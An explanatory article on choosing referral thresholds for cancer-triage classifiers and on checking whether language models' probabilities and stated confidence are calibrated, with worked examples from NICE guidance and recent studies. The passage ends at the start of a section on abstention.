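NICE lowered England's threshold from 5% to 3% in 2015. The new figure came from clinical consensus, according to *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians wanted to diagnose more cancers in good time without overloading the health service or worrying patients unnecessarily. They did not derive 3% from estimates of the harm each error does, so the ratio of 32 simply follows from the threshold they chose.

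Whether 32 needless referrals per cancer is reasonable may be easier to judge in terms of deaths. *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* cites a meta-analysis that found one extra death for every 10 patients whose bowel surgery was 12 weeks late. If each missed cancer meant a delay of that kind, a 3% threshold would lead to about 320 needless referrals for each death prevented. With the breast cancer figure of three extra deaths per 100 women, it would lead to about 1,000. Whether that is too many depends on what happens to the people referred. A thousand chest X-rays might be acceptable to prevent one death, but a thousand colonoscopies would be harder to justify.

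The harm done by a needless referral also depends on the length of the queue. If a clinic has no free appointments, one extra referral delays everyone behind it by one appointment until the clinic has a spare slot. If that takes eight weeks and 7% of patients have cancer, as in the Leeds figure, the patients with cancer wait a little over half a week longer in total, whatever the size of the clinic. Thirty-two needless referrals would add about 18 weeks to their combined wait, as much as a four-month delay for one missed patient. This calculation assumes that many short delays do as much harm as one long one, and nobody knows whether that is true. Still, a full clinic may need a different ratio from one with spare appointments.

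Capacity limits how far a health service can lower its threshold. England's bowel screening programme is cutting the amount of blood in a stool sample that triggers further investigation from 120 to 80 micrograms per gram. Pulse's *NHS England to lower FIT test threshold triggering bowel cancer investigation* reports that the change will increase screening colonoscopies by 35%. NHS England expects to find about 600 more bowel cancers early each year, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. It is phasing the change in and has until March 2028 to finish.

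### More than one possible cancer

A classifier that distinguishes between several cancers can make more than two kinds of error. A cost matrix lists a cost for each combination of what the patient has and what the service does. Suppose a woman's referral letter mentions bloating and a change in bowel habit. The classifier gives her a 2% chance of bowel cancer, a 2.5% chance of ovarian cancer and a 95.5% chance of neither. The costs below are invented, and one unit is the cost of one needless urgent referral.

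| What she has | Urgent bowel clinic | Urgent gynaecology clinic | Routine appointment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bowel cancer | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Ovarian cancer | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find the expected cost of each option, multiply each cost in its column by the matching probability and add up the results:

Bowel clinic: (0.02 × 0) + (0.025 × 8) + (0.955 × 1) = 1.16

Gynaecology clinic: (0.02 × 8) + (0.025 × 0) + (0.955 × 1) = 1.12

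Routine appointment: (0.02 × 32) + (0.025 × 32) + (0.955 × 0) = 1.44

The gynaecology clinic is the best choice, although "neither" is by far the most likely answer. A program that returned the most probable label would give her a routine appointment. A program that applied a 3% threshold to each cancer separately would do the same, because each cancer's probability is below 3%.

The result depends on the assumption that the wrong clinic notices the problem and passes her on within a few weeks, which is why a referral there has a cost of 8. If the clinic only ruled out the cancer it specialises in and discharged her, that cost could approach 32. Above about 24, the routine appointment has the lowest cost in this example, which means the service should find a better option, such as testing for both cancers before choosing a clinic.

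Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every wrong label equally. In triage, labelling a metastasis as lung cancer, as GPT-4o often did in the Tennessee study, would still bring the patient to a cancer specialist, whereas labelling it as benign might not.

### Lung cancer in Dutch GPs' notes

Schut and colleagues' study is a good test of these ideas because it reports how many people a text classifier would flag in general practice, and how many of them had cancer. The researchers took the records of 1.1 million patients from four networks of Dutch GP practices, two in Amsterdam and one each in Utrecht and Groningen. They excluded people under 40 and those with too little in their records, which left 525,526 patients. Of these, 2,386 (about 0.45%) had a lung cancer diagnosis in the national cancer registry.

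For each patient with cancer, the model used two years of consultation notes ending five months before diagnosis, which was about four months before a GP would typically have referred them. The method is older and simpler than a large language model. It represents words and phrases as numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near them, and a logistic regression turns those numbers into a probability of lung cancer. Adding age, sex and coded symptoms such as weight loss did not improve the model's performance.

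The researchers first pooled patients from the four networks, trained the model on 60% of them, tuned it on 20% and tested it on the rest, which gave an AUROC of 0.88. They then trained it on three networks and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each network in turn. The overall AUROC fell to 0.79. It was 0.81 or 0.82 in Amsterdam and Utrecht but only 0.72 in Groningen, where the model would rank a person without cancer above a person with it more than a quarter of the time.

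Schut and colleagues also set the threshold so that 3% of the flagged patients had lung cancer, to match the NICE figure. In the test group of about 105,000 people, the results were:

| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 291 | 9,409 |
| Not flagged | 185 | about 95,200 |

The model flagged 61% of the patients with cancer and left 91% of the patients without cancer unflagged. The paper describes flagged patients as having almost ten times the baseline risk, but their risk was 3% compared with a baseline of 0.45%, which is closer to seven times. These figures come from the mixed data, where the model had learned from other patients in the same networks. In a new network, it would probably find fewer cancers for the same number of false alarms.

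A flag also helps only if the next test finds the tumour. Schut and colleagues put the sensitivity of a chest X-ray at around 75%. If every flagged patient had one, the X-rays would show about 218 of the 291 cancers among them, which is less than half of the 476 in the test group. The true number may be lower, because the tumours would be four months younger than those in the patients GPs usually send for an X-ray. Nobody tested these patients earlier, so the study doesn't show how many of the cancers were visible at that point or how many lives an earlier diagnosis would have saved.

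Some of the flagged patients might have qualified for a test without any software. Under NICE's referral guideline for England, *Suspected cancer* (2015), GPs should offer an urgent chest X-ray to people aged 40 and over who have two unexplained symptoms from a list that includes cough, fatigue and weight loss, or one if they have ever smoked. Schut and colleagues compared their model with when Dutch GPs referred people, not with what a guideline like this would have picked up.

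The study scored each patient once, whereas a tool in a GP's record system might run at every consultation. Schut and colleagues warn that the same medical history could then trigger the same alert repeatedly. They also can't say which words or phrases raise a patient's score, so a GP could not easily check an alert.

### Is it worth flagging 9,700 people?

Net benefit combines the cancers found and the false alarms into one number, using the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

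Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (flagged people with cancer), FP is the number of false positives (flagged people without it), N is everyone tested and p is the threshold. If p is 3%, p/(1 − p) is 0.031, so each false alarm cancels about one thirty-second of a cancer found. Flagging nobody scores zero, which makes zero the score to beat. For the Dutch model:

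291/105,105 − (9,409/105,105) × 0.03/0.97 = 0.00277 − 0.00277 = 0

A 3% referral threshold treats the benefit of finding one cancer as equal to the harm of about 32 false alarms. By that standard, the model has no net benefit, because 3% of the people it flags have cancer, which means about 32 false alarms for each cancer found. The same would be true of any classifier whose threshold was set so that 3% of flagged people had cancer.

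People with a 3% risk are worth referring, but a group with an average risk of 3% is not, because many people in it are below 3%. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 9% risk and 800 have a 1.5% risk. The first 200 include 18 people with cancer and the other 800 include 12, so the average risk is 3%. Flagging the first 200 brings a gain equivalent to finding about 12 cancers with no false alarms, but flagging the other 800 brings a loss of the same size.

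If a service referred only people whose individual risk was at least 3%, the average risk among those referred would be higher than 3%. The 7% figure from Leeds is what we would expect under such a rule. The Dutch model could therefore have a positive net benefit at a stricter threshold, though it would miss more than 185 cancers.

It could also be worthwhile if a false alarm did less harm. The next table keeps the same 9,700 flags and changes only how many false alarms are considered as harmful as one missed cancer.

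| Threshold (p) | False alarms that cancel one cancer found | Net benefit per 10,000 people |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99 | +18.6 |
| 2% | 49 | +9.4 |
| 3% | 32 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | −19.4 |

If a flag led only to a chest X-ray, a health service might accept 99 false alarms for each cancer found. The model would then do as much good as a test that found about 19 cancers in every 10,000 people with no false alarms. If a flag led straight to a specialist clinic, even 32 false alarms for each cancer found might be too many.

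### One threshold or several?

Nicholson and colleagues make a similar argument about referral guidelines in general. NICE's criteria rest mostly on the PPV of a symptom or test result, which averages the risk over everyone with that symptom or result. In their CA125 example, 9% of women at or above the usual cut-off of 35 units per millilitre have ovarian cancer. But a woman whose result is exactly 35 has a risk of only about 1%, because women with much higher results raise the average. Risk also varies with age. With a result of 38, it is 0.6% for a 45-year-old and 3.1% for a 70-year-old.

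Weight loss raises the same problem. In *Blood test trend versus single threshold abnormality to discriminate cancer from non-cancer*, Virdee and colleagues (2026) studied 275,205 people in England who had seen a GP about unexpected weight loss. Of these, 5% had cancer, which puts the group above the 3% threshold, but a 25-year-old in the group may be below it. They found that abnormal blood tests separated people with cancer from the rest better after adjusting for age and sex.

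A guideline that refers everyone in a group with an average risk of 3% will refer more people than software that refers only people whose own risk is at least 3%. Two classifiers could therefore both be sold as using "the NICE threshold" but send very different numbers of patients to hospital.

*Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2025) tests a threshold for individual risk using coded records rather than free text. Its model estimates a person's risk of having any of 15 types of cancer from their age, symptoms, medical history and other factors. In 2.6 million patients in England, a 3% threshold identified 82.6% of men with cancer and 77.4% of women with cancer. QCancer, an earlier model that some GP systems already use, identified 78.1% and 66.0%. The same threshold can therefore miss a larger share of cancers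 in one sex than in the other.

Nicholson and colleagues would go further and set different thresholds for different cancers. A cheap, low-risk first test such as FIT or a chest X-ray could justify a threshold below 3%, and an expensive or risky one such as endoscopy could justify a higher one. They want researchers to choose each threshold by analysing costs and benefits, which means applying the rule above with real numbers. They accept that a fixed threshold may be adequate where no evidence supports an alternative.

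There is still a good case for a single threshold. GPs can remember it, and patients can see that the same risk gets the same response whichever cancer is suspected. It doesn't depend on cost estimates, which are disputed and go out of date as queues grow. Many patients also have symptoms that could come from several cancers, like the woman with bloating, and if each cancer had its own threshold, her risk could fall below every one. A single threshold also makes it harder for a manufacturer to pick the one that makes its product look best.

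NICE has moved partly in this direction. In its replies to the consultation, it kept PPV as one of its measures, in line with the approach agreed for an earlier update. But in April 2026 it replaced the single CA125 cut-off with thresholds that depend on age. Pulse reported that it also set an age threshold of 60 for urgent investigation or referral of people with unexplained weight loss. Neither change alters the 3% figure. In a written answer to Parliament nine days after the update, a health minister said that NICE had no current plans to revise the guideline again (Ahmed, 2026, *Bowel Cancer*).

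A single threshold is easiest to defend if it means one default ratio for weighing missed cancers against needless referrals, applied to each person's total risk of cancer. A lower threshold makes sense where the first step is only a chest X-ray or a stool test. In either case, an average cancer risk of 3% across everyone a classifier flags is a poor target.

### Urgent messages at a cancer clinic

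The balance is different when a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a clinician's time. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on messages that patients with blood cancers had sent to a Kaiser Permanente clinic in Southern California. Their abstract, *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, appeared at the American Association for Cancer Research's meeting in April. The classifier is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt. It marks a message as urgent if a clinician should read it within 24 to 48 hours, and the label appears in the clinician's inbox.

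The abstract gives a sensitivity of 97.6%, a specificity of 84.5% and an F1 score of 89.1%. It also reports that the model processed 10,683 messages and that "433 messages were labeled as urgent". How to interpret the other figures depends on who labelled these messages, which isn't clear.

Suppose first that 433 messages, about 4% of the total, really were urgent. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 423 of them and about 1,591 of the 10,250 others. PPV would be 423 ÷ 2,014, or 21%, and F1 would be about 35%, far below 89%.

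An F1 of 89.1% with that sensitivity requires a PPV of 82%, which is possible only if about 42% of the test messages were urgent. All the figures fit a test on 100 messages, 42 of them urgent, in which the model caught 41 of the urgent messages and raised 9 false alarms. The abstract mentions a "stratified sample" that clinicians labelled, so the researchers probably included extra urgent messages on purpose. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity when urgent messages are rare, but the resulting PPV and F1 don't apply to a real inbox.

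Suppose instead that the model labelled 433 of the 10,683 messages as urgent. Its specificity across the whole inbox would then be at least 96%, because there would be at most 433 false alarms even if every flag were wrong. This could be consistent with the reported specificity if the non-urgent messages in the test were unusually hard to tell from urgent ones, but then we could not infer much about the inbox from the reported figure either.

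The AUROC of 91.05% adds no information beyond the sensitivity and specificity. When a classifier gives only a yes or a no, the AUROC is the average of those two figures, and (97.62% + 84.48%) ÷ 2 = 91.05%.

A PPV of 21% might still be acceptable here. Over the study year, the software would flag about 39 of the clinic's roughly 205 messages a week, and 8 of those 39 would be urgent. That is fewer than four false alarms for each urgent message flagged, and a false alarm only means that someone reads a message sooner than necessary. Missed urgent messages matter more, because if clinicians start with the flagged messages, those patients could wait longer for a reply than they would have without the software. At the reported sensitivity, about 10 urgent messages a year would go unflagged, but the test contained so few urgent messages that the true number could be above 30.

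## Can the probability a classifier gives be trusted?

A rule such as "refer anyone whose risk is above 3%" works only if the classifier's probabilities match how often patients actually have cancer. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these probabilities can be close to right on average but badly wrong for a particular finding. The confidence a chatbot states in its reply is usually too high and differs little between right and wrong answers.

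A classifier's "confidence" can mean either the probability that a patient has cancer or the probability that the classifier's answer is right. If a classifier answers "no cancer" with 97% confidence, the answer is very probably right, but the patient still has a 3% chance of cancer, which is enough for an urgent referral in England. A screen that showed only the answer and the 97% would make that risk easy to miss. When software labels a diagnosis or extracts a finding, the useful number is the probability that the answer is right, which is what most research measures.

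### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. To check it, researchers sort answers they can mark as right or wrong into bins by stated probability, then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. This invented example has 100 answers.

| Average probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
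|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
| 95% | 70 | 63 | 90% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots each bin with the probability the classifier gave on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect agreement between the two. The 55% bin would sit slightly above the line because the classifier was underconfident there. It was overconfident in the other two bins, which would sit below the line.

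Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average probability|

(0.10 × 0.05) + (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.06

The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of answers, p is the probability the classifier gave each one, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. At 95%, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025, so confident mistakes count heavily. The example scores 0.137 if every answer has its bin's average probability, and a perfect score on both measures is 0.

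The classifier in the example was right 82 times out of 100. A program that attached a probability of 82% to every answer would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.148, slightly worse than the classifier's.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, fine-tuning raised a model's F1 score from 0.819 to 0.986 while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. ECE got worse because the model had become underconfident.

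A more serious problem for triage is that researchers often measure calibration using ten bins of equal width, which puts everyone with a predicted risk between 0% and 10% in the same bin. Suppose a classifier gave a risk of 1% to people whose true risk was 4%. The gap of three percentage points would look excellent, but all of them would fall below the referral threshold. Anyone judging a triage tool should therefore ask how well it is calibrated near that threshold.

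In an overall calibration score, results for a common category can hide those for a rare one. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore calculates expected calibration error within each category as well as overall. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

### Asking the model how sure it is

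The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a generative model is to ask for one. The model produces the figure the same way as the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. It asked the models to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

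| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration, so a hospital can't assume that a more accurate model gives more reliable confidence figures. Calibration also varied by subject. The six models' average expected calibration error was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where they were consistently overconfident.

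Part of each ECE figure is probably noise, because Boie and colleagues calculated ECE on 100 questions at a time and then averaged the results. A perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.02 on 100 questions by chance alone, and more if its answers fell into several bins. Boie and colleagues also incorrectly say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten decisions. A model that always stated 60% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have the same ECE without ever being confidently wrong.

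*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) suggests one reason for the overconfidence, based on general exam questions. In one model, the ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.35 to 0.65 after instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to follow requests. Calibration recovered in some cases when the researchers presented the answer as the user's rather than the model's own. A developer who has to rely on stated confidence could try this.

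### Token probabilities

A generative model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. If the prompt asks for a single letter or category name, the probability of that token can serve as a measure of confidence. Getting this probability takes almost no extra computation, but not every provider lets users see it.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probability with stated confidence in nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. The models typically stated a confidence of 90 or more, whether they were right or wrong. Token probability was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence figure than a wrong one, ranged from 0.71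 to 0.87. For stated confidence, the AUROC ranged from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.70.

The best model in the test, GPT-4o, was right on 98% of the answers whose token probability was above the best cut-off and on 66% of those below it. When the model's stated confidence was used instead, the figures were 95% and 79%. Both sets of figures slightly overstate how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently.

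Using these probabilities to judge whether a patient has a disease also requires care. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance, before a test, that a patient has a disease. The probability a model gives the word "cancer" depends on the wording of the prompt and the model's training data, as well as on the patient.

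Token probabilities have a more natural use in extraction. As Mallick and Roy describe it, *CALM-RAD* by Gupta, Adams and Rangarajan (2026) uses them in TNM staging of head and neck cancer from radiology reports. TNM staging records the extent of the tumour (T), spread to lymph nodes (N) and distant metastasis (M). The system accepts GPT-4o's high-confidence labels automatically and sends the rest for review. The paper's title gives an accuracy of 96–100%. To judge that figure, a hospital would need to know what share of the labels the system accepted, because accepting only the easiest reports would push almost any model's accuracy towards 100%.

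### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, or in different wordings, and treat the level of agreement among its answers as confidence. This works with any model but multiplies the computation needed. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares this approach with the others on clinical text. In one test, six small open models sorted published case reports into seven conditions. The table gives averages over the six models.

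| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC for separating right answers from wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probability | 0.333 | 0.760 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.157 | 0.695 |
| Agreement across eight wordings | 0.213 | 0.694 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.187 | 0.584 |

Repeating the question was the most accurate of the four methods, with 76.7% of answers correct compared with about half for the others. But agreement between the answers did not reliably show which were wrong. Sharma and colleagues explain that a model can give the same wrong answer every time when all its answers share the same missing evidence or the same bias from the prompt. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also found that agreement between repeated answers made models look more reliable than they were. Larger models did better but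 remained overconfident.

Token probability had the worst ECE in the table but the best AUROC. A user who chose by ECE alone would have picked stated confidence and been less able to find the mistakes. Averages also hide some extreme cases. AlpaCare-7B, a model tuned for medicine, was almost certain of nearly every answer but was right on only 5.4% of the case reports, worse than random guessing among seven conditions. Its ECE was 0.91.

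Sharma and colleagues propose a different method. For each possible diagnosis, a language model writes descriptions of invented patients who have it. Software converts these and the real patient's description into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Over several rounds, it raises the similarity required and keeps the diagnoses whose invented patients still match. A diagnosis's probability is its share of the remaining matches. On the case reports, the method was right 96.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.032 and an AUROC of 0.923.

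A simpler method may be enough for a hospital. Sharma and colleagues also tested a classifier that compares the patient's description with an average description for each diagnosis. They corrected its probabilities using a fifth of the cases, whose diagnoses were known. In a test with one of the six models, the simple classifier's ECE on the remaining cases was 0.015, against 0.017 for the new method. But the new method needs no labelled cases, which are scarce for rare cancers. It takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient, though a faster version exists, and it can't detect a bias shared by the model that writes the descriptions and the software that compares them.

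### When a good average hides a bad field

Encoders and decision models give each option a raw score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(option) = e^z(option) ÷ Σ e^z(all options)

The probabilities a classifier gives its options always add up to one, even if none of the options fits the text. Mallick and Roy's study of mouth cancer is the first to test such probabilities from decision models on clinical text. Each model answered 25 questions per report, for a total of 27,825 answers. The researchers compared these answers with a database the hospital had kept during routine care.

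| Model | Kind | Answers right | Reports with all 25 right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-flash | Generative, cloud | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Generative, local | 91.8% | 5.7% |
| Tev1 4B | Decision, local | 91.7% | 10.0% |
| Nimble 9B | Decision, local | 86.2% | 1.8% |

Across all answers, the two decision models looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.022 for Nimble and 0.026 for Tev1. Nimble had the better ECE despite making many more mistakes, but Tev1 had the better Brier score (0.067, against 0.089 for Nimble). High probabilities were usually trustworthy too. Tev1 gave 60% of its answers a probability of at least 0.95, and 98.9% of those answers were right.

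One of the 25 questions was whether the tumour had invaded bone. Tev1's average probability on that question was 0.845, but it was right only 50.3% of the time. In 532 reports the surgeon had removed no bone, so the right answer was "Bone not resected". Tev1 never chose that option and answered "Not involved" instead. Those 532 reports account for nearly all of its roughly 553 mistakes. Anyone reading the extracted data would think a pathologist had examined the bone and found it clear.

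The pooled ECE hides this because each question supplies only 4% of the answers. On bone invasion alone, Tev1's ECE was 0.370. If its probabilities on the other 24 questions had been perfect, the pooled figure would have been at most

0.04 × 0.370 = 0.015

which would pass for very good calibration. The gaps can also cancel out. Tev1 was overconfident about bone by 34 points on average, and if it had been underconfident by 1.4 points on everything else in the same bins, the pooled ECE would have been zero.

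Rare findings affect the pooled ECE even less. Tev1 missed 17 of the 33 tumours at the cut edge, but these misses make up only 0.06% of its answers. Even if Tev1 had been completely certain of all 17 wrong answers, they could have added no more than 0.0006 to the pooled ECE.

Mallick and Roy note that their pooled figures compare favourably with the 0.06 to 0.13 that Boie and colleagues found for stated confidence. The comparison is biased towards the decision models. Boie and colleagues calculated ECE for each specialty and then averaged, so errors in one specialty could not cancel out errors in another, while Mallick and Roy pooled everything before calculating it. The tasks were also different, and many pathology reports state the answer outright.

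### Passing on the doubtful answers

If probabilities are informative, a hospital can accept the confident answers and pass the rest to a stronger model or a person. Mallick and Roy simulated this arrangement, called a cascade, on the same reports. Replacing the Tev1 answers whose probability was below 0.94 with answers from GLM-5.3-flash raised accuracy from 91.7% to 98.2%. These were 38% of the answers, or nine or ten per report. The second model has to be clearly better than the first. With Qwen3.5 9B as the second model, accuracy never rose above 92.7%.

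The saving is limited because, at every threshold from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of reports contained one or more answers to pass on. A person checking those answers would have to open nearly every report, but would have fewer questions to answer in each. If the stronger model runs in the cloud, the text of nearly every report leaves the hospital, which removes much of the reason for using a local model first. GLM-5.3-flash was also slightly more accurate alone (98.6%) than in the cascade.

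A threshold can pick out mistakes only if they tend to have lower probabilities than right answers. When a classifier misreads the same kind of sentence in the same way every time, it may give its wrong answers probabilities as high as its right ones, so the threshold keeps both or passes on both. Mallick and Roy conclude that a threshold cannot catch this kind of error, but their own results show that a very strict one catches some. Tev1 got 553 answers wrong on bone alone, while the cascade left about 500 wrong across all 25 questions, so GLM-5.3-flash must have corrected some of the bone mistakes. It could do so only because the threshold was high enough to send it more than a third of all answers. At 0.8, the cascade would probably have kept many more of the bone mistakes.

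Repeating the questions would not have helped either, because the answers rarely changed. When Mallick and Roy asked all 25 questions again on 100 reports, Tev1 changed 6 of its 2,500 answers and Nimble changed 3.

The researchers also tried nine rules that detect contradictions, such as a report of cancer in the lymph nodes with an N category of N0, which means no cancer was found there. Tev1's answers broke at least one rule in 91 reports and Nimble's in 112, compared with 23 in the hospital's database. Such rules are useful and easy to apply, but none of the nine checked for Tev1's mistake about bone. The researchers found that mistake because they had reliable answers to compare with Tev1's, question by question.

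### The same model with fewer questions

Nimble's worst results were on the T category, which runs from T1 for a small tumour to T4 for one that has invaded nearby structures. The model just had to copy the category from the report, but it was right only 49% of the time. It answered T0, meaning no tumour found, for 194 of the 332 tumours the pathologist recorded as T2.

Nimble's accuracy on the T category depended on how many questions Mallick and Roy sent at once. On a sample of 200 reports, it was 0.49 when they sent all 25 questions together and 0.85 when they sent two. Tev1's accuracy was 0.99 either way. Reversing or shuffling the list of options made almost no difference, although Mallick and Roy had suspected that its order caused the errors because the wrong answers for T1, T2 and T3 tumours were each exactly three places too early in the list.

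The researchers' unconfirmed explanation is that the software gave Nimble all 25 questions each time it answered one, so the options for the other questions interfered with its answer. Nimble processed more than five times as much text per question as Tev1, which is consistent with this explanation.

When sent fewer questions, Nimble gave the right T category for 169 of the 170 reports that stated one, but it also gave a T category for 29 of the 30 reports that stated none. A hospital that checked only reports with a stated T category would wrongly conclude that sending fewer questions had fixed the problem.

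### Correcting the probabilities

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training without changing the classifier itself. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax formula converts the scores to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and T = 2, for example, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a probability of 98% (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 87.5% (odds of 7 to 1).

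Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers. It takes a score, s, and calculates

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

where a stretches or compresses the scores and b shifts them all up or down. For both methods, the developer needs labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and chooses the numbers that make the probabilities fit those cases best.

*ConfTriage* (2026), a system that uses a language model to triage lung nodules, applied Platt scaling to the model's stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by half, from 0.085 to 0.042. At the chosen threshold, the model could decide 77% of cases without a specialist, up from 65%. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.1239 to 0.1230, because Platt scaling normally keeps cases in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one still does after scaling.

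Recalibration can make decisions worse. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that language models' raw probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Recalibrating them with Platt scaling improved the Brier score, but for gastric cancer and acute leukaemia it reduced net benefit, which weighs cancers found against false alarms. The scaling squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow band, which for gastric cancer lay around 50%. A service using any threshold outside such a band would flag everyone or no one. Isotonic and beta calibration, which are more flexible, gave better results.

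Recalibration would not have fixed Tev1's answers on bone either. A single correction for all 25 questions would have barely changed their probabilities, because the pooled probabilities were already close to correct. A separate correction for the bone question would have lowered its average probability to about 50%, in line with its accuracy. Most of the answers would then have been sent for checking, but the correction would not have changed the wrong answer, "Not involved", to the right one, "Bone not resected".

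Labelled cases for extraction are reports that someone has read and checked, but for risk estimates, researchers need many patients and have to wait to see who develops cancer. Among 1,000 people with a true risk of 3%, about 30 will have cancer, but chance could make the number anywhere from about 20 to 40. A sample of 1,000 is therefore only just large enough to tell a 3% risk from a 2% or 4% risk.

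### When the patients or the text change

A correction fitted to one group of patients can fail in another because the probability of cancer depends on prevalence. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated at an urgent clinic where 7% of patients have cancer, and a GP practice where 1% do starts using it. If notes about people with cancer read the same in both places, and so do notes about people without it, the odds change in proportion to the odds of cancer in each group:

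new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

A patient with a probability of 20% at the clinic has odds of 0.25. At the practice, the odds become

0.25 × (0.0101 ÷ 0.0753) = 0.034

which is a probability of about 3%. Without a correction, the software would overstate this patient's risk sixfold. Temperature scaling can't fix the problem, because with two options a probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the value of T. Platt scaling can, by changing b, but only if someone knows the new prevalence or has labelled cases from the new setting. Even then the formula is only approximate, because notes about people with cancer read differently in general practice, where the disease is usually at an earlier stage.

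Sharma and colleagues' method lets the user set the starting probability of each diagnosis, which could in principle reflect local prevalence. They tested this on invented descriptions of three mouth conditions, one of them cancer. When they gave a wrong diagnosis a starting probability of 71%, the average probability of the right one still rose from 14% to 94%. The descriptions were clear and there were only three options, so real notes would be a harder test. Users can't set the starting probabilities in the faster version of the method because training fixes them.

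Changes in the text are harder to correct for because no formula predicts their effect. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that a language model's assessment of its own answers becomes less reliable when the material differs from what it has seen before. A new report template or a different scanning program could have this effect even if the classifier itself has not changed.

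Changing only the number of questions in each request can make a recalibration wrong, as Nimble's T categories show. Suppose a hospital had recalibrated Nimble's T-category answers while sending 25 questions at a time. The correction would have lowered their average probability to about 49%. If the hospital then switched to two questions at a time, 85% of the answers would be right, but the old correction would send many correct answers for checking. Switching in the other direction would be more dangerous, because about half the answers would be wrong while their probabilities might still average 85%. Mallick and Roy therefore advise hospitals to validate a decision model in exactly the configuration they will use, including the number of questions in each request.

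## What happens when the classifier is allowed to decline a case?

A classifier that can decline doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes on the ones it answers, but someone else has to handle the rest. The best evidence comes from American cancer registries, where software codes about a third of pathology reports by itself and leaves most of the others to staff. The reports it declines tend to describe rare cancers, cancers that have spread, or cancers that are easily confused with one another. These reports can wait for weeks in a registry with little harm, but the same delay to a referral letter could harm the patient.

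A classifier abstains when it declines a case, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Declining more cases lowers a classifier's coverage but usually raises its accuracy on the cases it still answers, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

### A confidence cut-off

The simplest method is to accept an answer if its probability is above a cut-off and pass on the rest, as Mallick and Roy did in their cascade. The cut-off can come from costs, in the same way as a referral threshold. If p is the probability that an answer is right, C_error the cost of a wrong answer and C_review the cost of a review, passing the answer on is better when

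1 − p > C_review ÷ C_error

If preventing one wrong code is worth 20 reviews, the classifier should decline any case where its answer has less than a 95% probability of being correct. This assumes that the reviewer is always right and that the probabilities are well calibrated. It also leaves out the harm caused by waiting for the review.

### Training a classifier to abstain

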